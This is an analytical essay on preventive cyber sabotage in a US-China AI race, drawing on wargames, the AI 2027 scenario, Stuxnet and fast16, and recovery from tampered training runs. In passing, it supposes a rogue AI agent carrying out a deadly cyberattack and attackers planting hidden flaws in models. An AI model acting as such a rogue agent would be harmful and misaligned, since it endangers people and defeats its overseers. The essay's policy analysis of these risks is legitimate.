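An adviser who forgets about retaliation will recommend the attack whether the lead would be permanent or temporary, while one who remembers it will do so only if the lead would be permanent. An adviser who expects a permanent lead would change their mind only if retaliation did more than 12 points of harm, which is more than the permanent lead itself would do. The lack of an opponent should therefore distort the advice of moderate players most. A live Chinese team might do little to restrain the players most convinced that the first mover would win.

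In Robot Insurgency, players said they would treat a deadly cyberattack as an act of war if China turned out to be responsible. But the format doesn't make them consider whether Beijing would see an American attack the same way, although players can imagine retaliation and experienced officials surely do. Even when the facilitator asks them to reconsider their first response, they have just learned the next part of RAND's script rather than the result of their own recommendation.

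Players who have to imagine China's response can also be too cautious. The Naval War College players feared escalation but didn't retaliate for cyberattacks themselves. If Chinese leaders would show similar restraint, a committee that imagined the worst would overestimate how dangerous sabotage is. We can't tell from an exercise without an opponent whether players are too cautious or not cautious enough. The format probably makes them more willing to attack, since they can dismiss an imagined response more easily than a real one.

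An exercise without an opponent also makes cooperation look easy. The players who wanted an entente with China didn't have to negotiate one, and such talks rarely succeeded in Intelligence Rising. Similarly, a committee that recommends sabotage in such an exercise doesn't have to face the mutual sabotage that RAND's mathematical model of the AGI race predicts.

RAND's April 2026 game Breakwater is about instability in the US-China AI rivalry. That subject is closer to preventive sabotage than a general discussion of preparedness is. But we could learn little from the number of cyberattacks in such a game without knowing what players had to give up to attack and whether the victim could respond.

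An AI could also play the opponent. In CSIS's *Red Kraken* exercise in July 2026, members of two US House committees played Washington, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The exercise concerned AI-enabled cyber threats rather than attacks on AI projects, but an agent that adapts to the American side's moves could give a Day After committee the response it now lacks. That response might not resemble Beijing's, since past operations offer little guidance on how China would react to losing its most important AI project.

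## How did the victims respond?

When a team in Intelligence Rising stole a rival's AI secrets on the last turn, the theft sometimes led to a wider conflict, sometimes to talks and sometimes to no reaction. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say how often each happened. Published accounts contain even less about how victims responded to sabotage, so that evidence comes mostly from exercises with other targets and from one written scenario about an AI race.

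Victims responded in six ways: absorbing the attack, hardening their defenses, sabotaging the attacker in return, speeding up their own AI projects, negotiating and using force. Hardening is the best documented, partly because players could agree on it before they knew who had attacked them.

### Absorbing the attack

If nobody reacted to a last-turn theft in Intelligence Rising, both blocs could go on to deploy RTAI. The victim had little time left in the game and still had its own technology, which may explain a lack of reaction better than restraint does. If an attack had halted the victim's project instead, the victim would have lost more and might have reacted differently.

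Some victims didn't respond earlier because they didn't know about the theft. Teams that had failed to secure their systems were often surprised late in the game to find that a rival had what they had spent hours building. Sabotage is likely to draw a faster response than theft, because the victim notices at once that a project has halted, even if the cause is unclear. The exception is a hidden flaw in a model, which the victim might also discover too late.

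### Hardening defenses

Teams in Intelligence Rising that pooled their cyber power could still lose, even when they matched the attacker's power, because the outcome depended on dice rolls. If each attack has a 50% chance of success, the defenders will stop three in a row only one time in eight.

The fullest public record of defenders' choices comes from Red Kraken, a July 2026 exercise in which members of Congress faced an AI agent playing Beijing. In the scenario, which CSIS set in the summer of 2027, a huge Chinese military exercise has effectively quarantined Taiwan, and US intelligence detects preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that American forces would need.

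Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved newer weaknesses, such as the AI software that helps to route cargo. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. The game had three moves:

1. The US team spread its defenses across both kinds of target. The agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days, while trains and planes kept running.
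2. The US team protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed. The agent attacked the ports again, along with the logistics software and IT services that connect shippers, terminals and the government.
3. The US team continued to defend a broad range of targets. The agent went after undefended AI logistics software, including the data it uses to forecast demand and schedule cargo.

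By the third move, the attacker was disrupting the machinery and also corrupting the information that American decisions relied on. It judged its success mainly by how much time it gained, as a saboteur of an AI project would.

The token rule helps explain why defense was so difficult. Suppose each side had 20 tokens and the defenders put two on each of ten targets. The attacker could win any target with five tokens, so it could win four. The defenders could protect some targets better only by leaving others weaker, and the agent adapted to whichever targets they left weaker. An AI developer has a similar problem because it must protect its training runs, data centers, research networks and suppliers at the same time.

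Members of Congress also had to decide how closely to work with the private companies that run the networks, and whether moving US forces would deter China or escalate the crisis, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). The organizers asked reporters to leave so the players could speak freely. CSIS describes only how the US team defended itself, so we learn little from the exercise about whether the members would have retaliated.

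### Can an AI play Beijing?

According to CSIS, the exercise shows how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing, because the agent's behavior resembled real Chinese operations such as the Volt Typhoon intrusions into American infrastructure. But the designers had trained the agent on past Chinese operations, so these similarities aren't independent evidence. The agent also learned from public information, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), and public information is unlikely to reveal how Chinese leaders would behave in an unprecedented crisis.

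*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes another game, held in November 2025, in which ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO defense attachés and senior military representatives. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT blocked the way with armed coast guard ships, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged media footage and ordered deniable underwater operations.

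The attachés and outside specialists on Russia found this behavior coherent and recognizable, but too measured. The AI never made a nuclear threat or took a disproportionate risk, and it seemed to keep up the pressure whatever NATO did. The designers' instructions had penalized escalation, which probably explains some of the caution.

Other experiments disagree on whether AI players are too aggressive or too cautious. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China crisis. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a game about Taiwan, the humans escalated while the AI played defensively. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research that found a model's decisions in a crisis can change when researchers reword the prompt or rerun the simulation.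 *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) found that models approximate human choices fairly well but may represent adversarial viewpoints poorly.

An agent like Red Kraken is probably good at finding gaps in a defense, since anyone can check whether the gaps exist. There is much less reason to trust its predictions of when Beijing would escalate, and in this exercise it played only the attacker.

### Answering in kind

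The most detailed example of a government answering an attack on an AI project with sabotage comes from a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), in which the American company OpenBrain races its Chinese rival DeepCent. In February 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model. One of OpenBrain's AI systems notices the transfer, which shows clear signs of a state operation. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team, and the president authorizes cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent.

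The attacks do no serious immediate damage, because China has already concentrated 40% of its AI computing power at a heavily protected site. Both governments reposition military forces around Taiwan to show they are serious. DeepCent hurries to get the stolen model running to speed up its own research.

This episode comes from a written scenario, not a game. About 25 tabletop exercises informed the scenario, but Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say whether players in any of them responded to theft with sabotage. The episode shows what people who had seen many such games considered plausible.

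It also shows how each side can think it is only getting even. The US government responds to espionage with sabotage, which is more escalatory, but the theft could do more lasting harm to America's lead than a failed attack does to China's project.

Even unsuccessful sabotage has some effect later in the scenario. By August, China fears American cyberattacks and is leaving chips at its less protected sites out of the main project, which loses their computing power without anyone attacking them.

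### Racing faster

A victim can defeat the purpose of the sabotage by speeding up its research in response. DeepCent does this in *AI 2027*, though with the help of a stolen model. Speeding up would be harder for a project that an attacker had damaged.

The exercises offer some evidence that victims would respond by deploying AI quickly. In Intelligence Rising, facilitators found that late-game military conflict gave teams a strong incentive to rush to deploy their systems amid the confusion. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, which involved a deadly cyberattack of unknown origin, at least some players in every run wanted plans for quickly developing and deploying AI for cyber defense.

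Representative Michael McCaul, who led the members taking part in Red Kraken, afterward called for "a decisive American lead in the AI race", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. He may well have believed this already, but a lawmaker who has just defended against an AI-enabled attacker in an exercise probably won't want to slow down American AI.

The value of sabotage to the attacker depends on how much of the delay remains after the victim's extra effort. If an attack delays a project by three months, and the frightened government then provides enough money and computing power to recover two, the attacker has gained one month and made an enemy. The government might also save time by cutting safety work, which would make the race more dangerous for both sides.

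### Talking or using force

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that late thefts sometimes led the rival blocs to negotiate. A theft can make talks more attractive to the bloc that was ahead because it no longer has a lead to protect. Sabotage might make talks less attractive to the victim by leaving it behind and afraid to negotiate from weakness.

In *AI 2027*, China is behind and interested in an arms control treaty, but its overtures fail because the American side prefers to extend its lead. The overtures aren't a direct response to sabotage, but their failure shows why a victim's willingness to negotiate might not be enough to secure a treaty.

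At other times, thefts late in a game of Intelligence Rising led to further cyberattacks or military force. Based on their experience with the game, the facilitators believe that the theft of AI secrets is among the most likely triggers for a conventional or nuclear war near the end of an AI race.

Not every exchange got out of control. In one example, China blocks Taiwan's exports of computer chips, which slows AI research at American companies. The US response makes the world less stable, but the escalation remains contained. This is only indirect evidence about cyber sabotage, because the US was responding to a blockade.

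*AI 2027* also includes preparations for force. In August 2027, the White House asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centers as a last resort if America's lead is threatened. It does so because it fears losing the race, rather than in response to any particular cyberattack. A government with that fear might use force after a fairly small act of sabotage, or without one.

### Choosing a response before knowing the culprit

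The four runs of Robot Insurgency, which RAND reported on in October 2025, show how much a victim's response can depend on whom it blames. In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. The players don't know who is responsible.

Smith and colleagues found that players favored responses that were incompatible with one another:

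- **If China was responsible**, players wanted to act forcefully to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- **If terrorists were responsible**, they thought the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- **If a rogue AI was responsible**, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks before the AI could spread.

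A president can't easily mobilize against China and ask for its help at the same time. Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback, because players worried about further attacks, and this uncertainty made them favor more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

In the second turn, set a week later, players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. A president who had already confronted China would now need its cooperation. All four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing for dealing with a rogue AI, and they thought the two governments should set it up before a crisis.

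Players also looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted that the government could shut down the right systems quickly, and they worried about the wider economic and social effects of emergency measures.

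For an AI project, isolating a data center is far from free of regret, since it stops or slows the work there.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation, held in Washington in April 2025, that resembles an attack on an AI project even more closely. Participants faced an apparent loss of control over an AI at a leading laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough to AGI. They struggled to work out how to verify the intelligence and what response would be proportionate. The exercise is further evidence of confusion, but it can't show whether participants were restrained because the institute doesn't report which responses they chose.

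### When a training run fails

The players in Robot Insurgency knew that a cyberattack had occurred, but they wanted a way to tell whether an AI agent had caused it by accident. A developer whose training run fails may not know whether there was an attack at all, because the cause could be a software fault, a disgruntled employee, a foreign government or the AI itself.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foreign state tampers with 5% of training runs. Tampering causes a certain kind of failure 80% of the time, and ordinary faults cause it in 20% of the other runs. Out of 1,000 runs, sabotage would cause 40 such failures and ordinary faults 190, so the chance that a particular failure was sabotage is about 17%.

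If the same failure happens during a crisis, when the developer thinks a third of runs are targets, the chance of sabotage rises to 67%. The evidence from the failed run is the same, but sabotage is now the leading explanation instead of an unlikely one. A developer that overestimates how many runs are targets will also overestimate the chance that sabotage caused the failure.

Each explanation calls for a different response. The table adapts the findings from Robot Insurgency to a failed run, so its last two columns are inferred.

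| Suspected cause | Likely response | Cost if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault | Fix the fault and restart | An intruder may spoil the next run |
| Foreign state | Bring in the government, which may retaliate | The government punishes a state that did nothing |
| Employee | Restrict access and investigate staff | Research slows and colleagues lose trust |
| The AI itself | Isolate the model and perhaps warn rivals | The project loses time and reveals a weakness |

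Some measures help a developer whatever the explanation, such as preserving the records of the run and keeping earlier copies of the model where an intruder couldn't reach them. These make it easier to restart before anyone knows who was responsible. They also give the government time, since it doesn't have to retaliate immediately to save the project.

The government would depend heavily on the developer for evidence. Players in Robot Insurgency noted that officials would need information from the owners of the affected networks, and that most AI expertise is in private companies. A company might blame a foreign state rather than admit an expensive mistake, or hide a real attack to avoid alarming investors. Officials would have to decide whether to confront a nuclear power based partly on the company's word.

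### The outages of November 2026

Recent real failures showed how easily people can see an attack where there is no evidence of one. Within about a week, Microsoft's email and other workplace tools went down, a malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, JPMorgan Chase had delays processing transactions, and the National Security Agency lost an internal network for classified communications. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the incidents were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026).

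Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" that hackers or another state were involved in the US outages, according to ABC News' *Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked* (2026). *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin as 98 percent certain that it wasn't a cyberattack, and also describes panic buying. In *MAGA questions Trump administration after wave of tech outages* (Matthews, 2026), the Trump supporter Laura Loomer calls the outages "very clearly a coordinated cyber attack", without offering evidence.

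Anyone who suspected an attack could also point to two real security incidents. Unidentified hackers had breached an unclassified CIA system that month, and researchers had separately found malicious code linked to Optimizely, a company whose software many large websites use. Neither incident shows that hackers caused the outages, but a government under pressure might be tempted to link them to the outages.

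The NSA's outage came from an attempt to improve security, according to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Officials were repairing recently discovered software flaws, and some systems didn't come back up as expected. An AI developer that rushed to secure its systems after a suspected attack could similarly cause another failure and mistake it for a second attack.

The outages happened while President Trump was preparing to meet Xi Jinping in China, and the administration could wait for technical explanations. If several American AI data centers had failed just after China threatened to sabotage them, engineers might have needed just as long to find the faults, but the president would have been under far more pressure to respond before they found them.

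## What has cyber sabotage of a strategic program achieved in practice?

Stuxnet, the best-documented cyber sabotage of a strategic program, damaged Iran's uranium enrichment program but did not stop it. The malware probably broke about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed the program.

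In some games, sabotage works better than it has in practice. This was a deliberate choice in the International Crisis Wargame, and in Intelligence Rising a team can decide on an attack and halt a rival's project in a single turn. The American attacks in *AI 2027* are closer to the historical record because they do DeepCent little immediate harm.

### A thousand centrifuges

Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz used centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form of uranium that reactors and bombs need. The US government feared that the plant would lead to a nuclear weapon and wanted to slow the program. According to Aanonsen's *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (2025), President George W. Bush disliked both of his options, which were to support an Israeli airstrike or to continue negotiations that might fail and might not reassure Israel. He reportedly asked for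 a third option, and US Strategic Command proposed a cyber operation, which the United States and Israel spent years preparing. The operation made the centrifuges shake themselves apart while the control room displayed normal readings, and managers at Natanz blamed human error.

By November 2009, Iran had installed 8,692 centrifuges at the plant. Over the next few months it replaced about 1,000 of them, according to Albright, Brannan and Walrond's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010). Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, said that up to 10% could fail in a normal year, or about 870 at a plant of that size. The attack therefore seems to have added roughly a year's worth of ordinary breakage.

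Even that is an inference, because Albright and colleagues couldn't confirm that Natanz had the equipment Stuxnet targeted. They also considered poorly made parts as a cause, though these wouldn't explain why the machines had run for so long before failing. The timing does fit Stuxnet, and Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges".

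**The length of the delay** is more disputed than the number of broken machines. Iran's production of low-enriched uranium rose during the months of heavy breakage, perhaps because operators first replaced broken machines in the parts of the plant that were still producing. Iran reported making 471 kilograms between October 18, 2010 and February 5, 2011, according to BASIC's *Latest IAEA assessment of Iran’s nuclear program echoes recent Agency reports*. That is about 130 kilograms a month, despite a brief halt to all enrichment in mid-November, which The Iran Primer's *Iran’s Nuclear Setbacks* describes as unexplained. The Cato Institute reports that the stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

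In February 2011, Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet's effect "significant", Dawn reported, because it had delayed the plant's expansion and used up scarce replacement machines, but they found that it hadn't delayed the buildup of enriched uranium. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, whom the Cato Institute quotes, thought Stuxnet had at best slowed enrichment temporarily. Barzashka (2013) argues in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that the attack was neither very effective nor well timed, and may even have benefited Iran.

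Stuxnet's effect is hard to settle because nobody knows how fast the plant would have grown without it. Production was still far below what the machines were designed for, and a rising stockpile doesn't prove that the attack failed. But most of these assessments are compatible, because a plant can expand more slowly while still producing more each month. The comparison is discouraging for an attacker trying to delay an AI project, who would care most about when the rival finishes, because Stuxnet disrupted Iran's output less than its plans for expansion.

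The loss mattered more because Iran couldn't easily buy replacements. In the 2011 update, Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran might have enough material for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges. It had about 9,000 in place, and had lost roughly 1,000 to routine breakage and another 1,000 to the suspected attack. On those figures, it could build only 1,000 to 4,000 more. An AI developer that can't import new chips would be similarly vulnerable to anything that permanently damaged its existing ones.

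### Iran's response

The managers didn't know they were under attack while the centrifuges were breaking, so their initial calm isn't evidence of restraint. Once the Iranian government knew, it played the attack down. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said vigilant staff had found the malware before it could harm equipment. If Stuxnet broke the centrifuges, his claim is inconsistent with the IAEA's figures. Even so, denying the damage may have reduced the pressure on the government to retaliate.

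Iran also shut down many centrifuges, which probably limited further damage. Its engineers replaced the broken ones despite international sanctions, according to *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), Daily Alert's summary of press reporting on the IAEA's records. According to the Cato Institute, cyberattacks may have spurred Iran to produce more.

Iran retaliated later, with cyberattacks. Aanonsen cites scholars who believe Stuxnet made cyber operations a priority for Iran's security services, and who point to Iran's use of data-wiping malware in 2012. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet. One would expect this from most of the older wargaming research, but Iran was also much weaker than the United States and could rebuild what it had lost.

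### Did sabotage replace force?

Israel did not bomb Natanz in 2010, and in November 2013 Iran agreed to freeze parts of its program temporarily while it negotiated. Someone who thinks sabotage can replace force could say that Stuxnet gave diplomacy a chance. If Israel was otherwise about to strike, avoiding that attack was a large benefit compared with the loss of a few machines.

But the attack left Iran with the knowledge, the workforce and most of the machines, so the reason for using force remained. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran, including Natanz, in a twelve-day campaign. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

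Sabotage therefore at most delayed the use of force, and it probably accounts for only a small part of the fifteen years between the two attacks. Sanctions, negotiations and changes of government in all three countries also mattered. We can't know whether the bombing would have come sooner without Stuxnet.

Bombing may not have ended the program either. Iran declared the Isfahan plant to the IAEA last year but hasn't let inspectors in. Inspectors haven't returned to the bombed sites either, and Murphy reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) that the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still pressing Iran to admit them in November 2026. Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The strikes did far more damage than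 Stuxnet, but they left other governments less able to tell what Iran still had.

The value of a delay depends on what happens during it. A delay of a few months made little difference to a nuclear program that lasted for decades, but in an AI race the attacker might need only a few months to overtake its rival.

### False results

In April 2026, the security company SentinelOne published *fast16*, the first analysis of a sabotage tool with components from 2005. According to the report, the tool falsified the results of high-precision scientific calculations. Symantec's later, independent analysis, *Fast16*, confirms that the tool altered computer simulations of high explosives and concludes that the targets were simulations of nuclear detonations.

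Fast16 is a closer parallel to sabotaging a training run than Stuxnet is. It attacked an expensive computation without breaking any machines, and left the scientists with results they shouldn't have trusted.

The purpose of fast16 is more certain than its target or the attacker. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, considers it almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and says the attacker used it against Iran. Zetter, in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, describes Iran as the likely target and reports that the malware was meant to make engineers believe their simulated tests were failing. Sources differ on whether fast16 came before Stuxnet or was in use at the same time. They may be counting from different dates, since Stuxnet was in development for years before outsiders discovered it.

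Nobody has measured how much time the victims lost. Symantec thinks fast16 would probably have delayed a nuclear weapon, but doesn't know how the scientists reacted to the false results. The attackers adapted the tool to as many as ten versions of the simulation software, and seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. The scientists may have noticed something strange, blamed the new software and gone back to the old version, which the attackers then targeted too. If so, the scientists lost time even though they could see that something was wrong.

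Zetter's article also shows bomb damage from recent months at a site linked to Iran's old nuclear weapons program. If Iran was the target of fast16, military force eventually followed that sabotage too, though again we can't tell whether the sabotage delayed the use of force.

### Speed, intensity and control

Why has cyber sabotage usually achieved so little? Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, explains it as a trade-off between three things an attacker wants:

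- **Speed** is how soon an operation produces its effect after work on it begins.
- **Intensity** is how badly it affects each target and how many targets it affects.
- **Control** is how well the attacker can direct the target system and limit what happens as a result.

An attacker that gains speed, damage or control usually loses some of the other two. All three depend on secrecy, because a victim that discovers an intruder can remove it. A rushed attacker has less time to study the target, so it makes more mistakes and is more likely to be noticed. A more destructive attack requires wider access, which also increases the risk of discovery. An attacker that wants both great damage and precise control has to work very slowly. Stuxnet took five years to develop, but it still spread far beyond Natanz, apparently by accident, and an antivirus company in Belarus found it.

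Maschmeyer tested the theory on Russian operations against Ukraine, where Russia had skilled hackers, inside knowledge and years of practice. If cyber operations can be fast, powerful and precise at the same time, we would expect some of these to be.

| Target or operation | Time from start to finish | What happened to the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential election, 2014 | 3 months | Ukraine undid it within 20 hours |
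| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Ukraine undid it within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Ukraine undid it within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | It destroyed data permanently, but also caused damage the attackers hadn't intended |

Maschmeyer rates the strategic value of the election attack and both power-grid attacks as negligible. In a later article, Maschmeyer (2022) adds that cyber operations become less effective as the attacker's goal becomes more important and urgent. Stopping a rival that is about to gain a decisive AI lead would be both important and urgent.

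On this theory, a government that starts preparing when it learns of a dangerous training run will usually be too late to do anything both powerful and precise. It would have needed to enter the rival's networks long before. Games with short turns tend to hide this problem, and so does Intelligence Rising, where five years of preparation would take two and a half turns.

Healey (2022) thinks Maschmeyer's theory leaves out several important factors. As Aanonsen summarizes the objection, one operation can hit many systems at once, and the effects of repeated operations add up. Healey also suspects that cyber operations have looked weak partly because states haven't yet used them when more was at stake. An article in War on the Rocks attributes the slowness of American cyber operations to how the US military organizes its cyber forces rather than to the technology. If that is right, a government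 could speed up its operations by reorganizing.

These objections weaken the prediction that sabotage will always disappoint, but they don't account for the quick recoveries in Ukraine. A state also can't count on repeating an attack after the victim has discovered the first one. The trade-off is a good default assumption for a game designer, who could still let a team avoid it if the team prepares for several turns or accepts a high risk of unintended damage.

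### What AI changes

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), Sulmeyer names three constraints that have kept cyber operations from having broad, lasting effects. Attackers struggle to predict what an operation will do. Complex secrecy rules make it harder for governments to use the capabilities they have. Governments also can't assemble enough experts to carry out sophisticated attacks at scale. Sulmeyer argues that AI agents will make cyber operations much more useful strategically, mainly by relieving the shortage of experts.

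That shortage is a large part of why attacks are slow. Sophisticated ones take months of planning and thousands of hours of labor, according to CNAS (2025), an American think tank. If an operation needs 4,000 hours of skilled work, ten people working 40 hours a week would take ten weeks, while 200 AI agents of similar skill, working around the clock, could finish in less than a day. In practice the agents would take longer, because some steps have to wait for others, or for a target that changes its habits only once a month. But with these agents, a government that previously had to choose one target could prepare attacks on dozens.

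AI seems likely to help less with Sulmeyer's other two constraints, side effects and secrecy rules. An agent can study a target more thoroughly than a small team can, but side effects also depend on how people and connected systems react. Secrecy rules are a matter of policy. In Maschmeyer's terms, AI would mostly provide speed, and perhaps scale, while control would remain difficult. Running dozens of intrusions at once also gives defenders more chances to find one.

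In 2026 there was public evidence of these changes in both attack and defense. In attack, the AI agent in the Red Kraken exercise chose targets well, though the game's token rules determined whether its attacks succeeded.

In 2026, editors at SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, observed that organizations were trying to automate the repair of software flaws as Anthropic and OpenAI gave more people access to their latest models. The editors warned that without automation, attackers would exploit those flaws before they were fixed, as had usually happened. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) also recommends using AI in cyber defense and running more wargames about AI-enabled attacks.

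It is unclear which side gains more. Faster repairs would protect an AI project, but any access a rival had secretly prepared would also stop working sooner. The rival might then attack earlier, as Curry's players did when they feared their cyber weapons would lose value. Hasty repairs are also risky, as the National Security Agency's November outage showed.

An AI project also differs from a power grid because it produces the technology that attackers and defenders both use. The leading developer can protect itself with models that its rivals don't have yet. A runner-up would often attack the best-defended target with weaker tools, unless it had stolen the leader's model first.

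### How fast could an AI project recover?

Natanz recovered quickly partly because its centrifuges broke so often that Iran had designed the plant to replace them without stopping. Equipment also fails routinely during large AI training runs, so developers regularly save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, and can restart from the latest one after an interruption.

The delay then depends mainly on how long the attack goes unnoticed. Suppose a developer is 60 days into a training run, saves a checkpoint every day, and needs ten days to investigate and repair the damage. The numbers below are invented.

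| What happened | Days to redo lost work | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| An attack stopped the run, and yesterday's checkpoint is sound | 1 | 11 days |
| Hidden tampering began 40 days ago | 40 | 50 days |
| Hidden tampering began 40 days ago, but spare chips double the speed of the repeated work | 20 | 30 days |
| No checkpoint is trustworthy | 60 | 70 days |

An obvious attack delays this developer by less than two weeks, most of it spent on the investigation. The developer can shorten the longer delays by protecting old checkpoints, checking the run more often and having spare chips available. In a close race, though, spare chips may be scarce, because leaving chips idle slows training when nobody attacks.

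**Isolating the network** helps, but Stuxnet apparently reached the control systems at Natanz even though they had no internet connection. Isolation probably made the attack slower and more expensive. It would be harder to maintain at an AI company, where researchers need constant access to the system and the same data centers may serve customers.

Lost trust could last longer than any of these delays. SentinelOne points out that the scientists could have defeated fast16 by repeating their calculations on a separate, uninfected system. A simulation has a correct answer, so two uninfected systems should agree, but a new AI model has no such answer to compare it with. The developer could train the model again on a separate system, but that would cost as much as the original run, and the two models might differ for reasons other than sabotage.

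The developer could instead test the suspect model and decide how much doubt to accept. An attacker may have planted a flaw that appears only in rare situations, so passing a thousand tests would reduce the doubt but not remove it. The developer could also return to an older model, as the scientists in the fast16 case may have returned to older software. Work could then continue, but the project would lose any progress made with the new model.

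The problem gets worse if the suspect model has already helped build its successor. Engineers may then have to check the code it wrote, the data it selected and the experiments it evaluated, long after the data center is running normally again.

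## Would restraint survive if a decisive AI lead were at stake?

Attackers would probably show less restraint than in most older wargames, because even an unreliable cyberattack can seem worth trying if the alternative is lasting domination by a rival. Victims' responses are harder to predict. They would have strong reasons to avoid war with a nuclear power, but losing a decisive AI lead would matter far more than most of the losses that earlier players tolerated.

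The existing games don't isolate the effect of higher stakes, so this question depends mostly on theory and expert judgment.

### Attacking before it is too late

A preemptive attack is meant to stop an enemy attack that seems imminent. Some writers on AI also use the word for preventive attacks, which are meant to stop a threat that may come later. An attack on a training run would normally be preventive, since the attacker fears what the rival might do with the finished model.

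Suppose Norland is about to gain a decisive lead over Veska, as in the crisis imagined at the start. Norland could promise to share the benefits of its AI and leave Veska's government alone, and might be sincere. But once Norland has the lead, nobody can punish it for breaking the promise. Veska knows this, so it may attack while it still can, even though both countries would be better off if Norland made the promise and kept it.

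The political scientist James Fearon analyzed this commitment problem in a 1995 article, "Rationalist Explanations for War". The problem can lead to war even if neither government is aggressive or misinformed.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, applies the problem to a US lead in artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important area. China would remember that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments that challenged its core interests. Once the United States had ASI, ordinary international pressure would no longer work on it, so almost nothing it had done beforehand would bind it. One possible exception is to build the AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to create a successor without this rule. The United States might not want to accept such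 a strict limit, and China would have to trust that no unrestricted copy existed.

Delaney also considers whether the United States might keep its promise out of self-interest. Even with a decisive lead, subduing China could divert resources from rapid economic growth, end profitable trade and put American cities at risk from any surviving nuclear weapons. The argument is reasonable, but China's independence would depend on American leaders continuing to find it convincing.

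A government that expects to lose decisively may attack even if its prospects are poor. Karl Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive loss in the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) might feel similarly desperate. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania.

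### Beliefs that raise or lower the odds

The most direct study of the question is by Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The newsletter Import AI quotes its four main variables:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
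- how well different preventive attacks would work
- how much those attacks would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first country to get it will keep its advantage. It is less likely if they expect AGI to spread quickly or to change military power only slowly.

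Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A plausible reason is that only a state that already has AGI can use it in the attack.

That finding differs from accounts of Intelligence Rising, where the facilitators mostly describe runners-up attacking leaders. A leader that had just reached AGI might sabotage the runner-up to keep it from catching up. Both findings could be true, since one concerns war and the other includes cyberattacks that stayed well short of war.

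Leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. Mueller therefore advises the country in the lead not to oversell AGI's military potential when its rival is insecure. But he admits that the US government has little influence on perceptions of AGI compared with AI companies, which have a strong incentive to impress investors.

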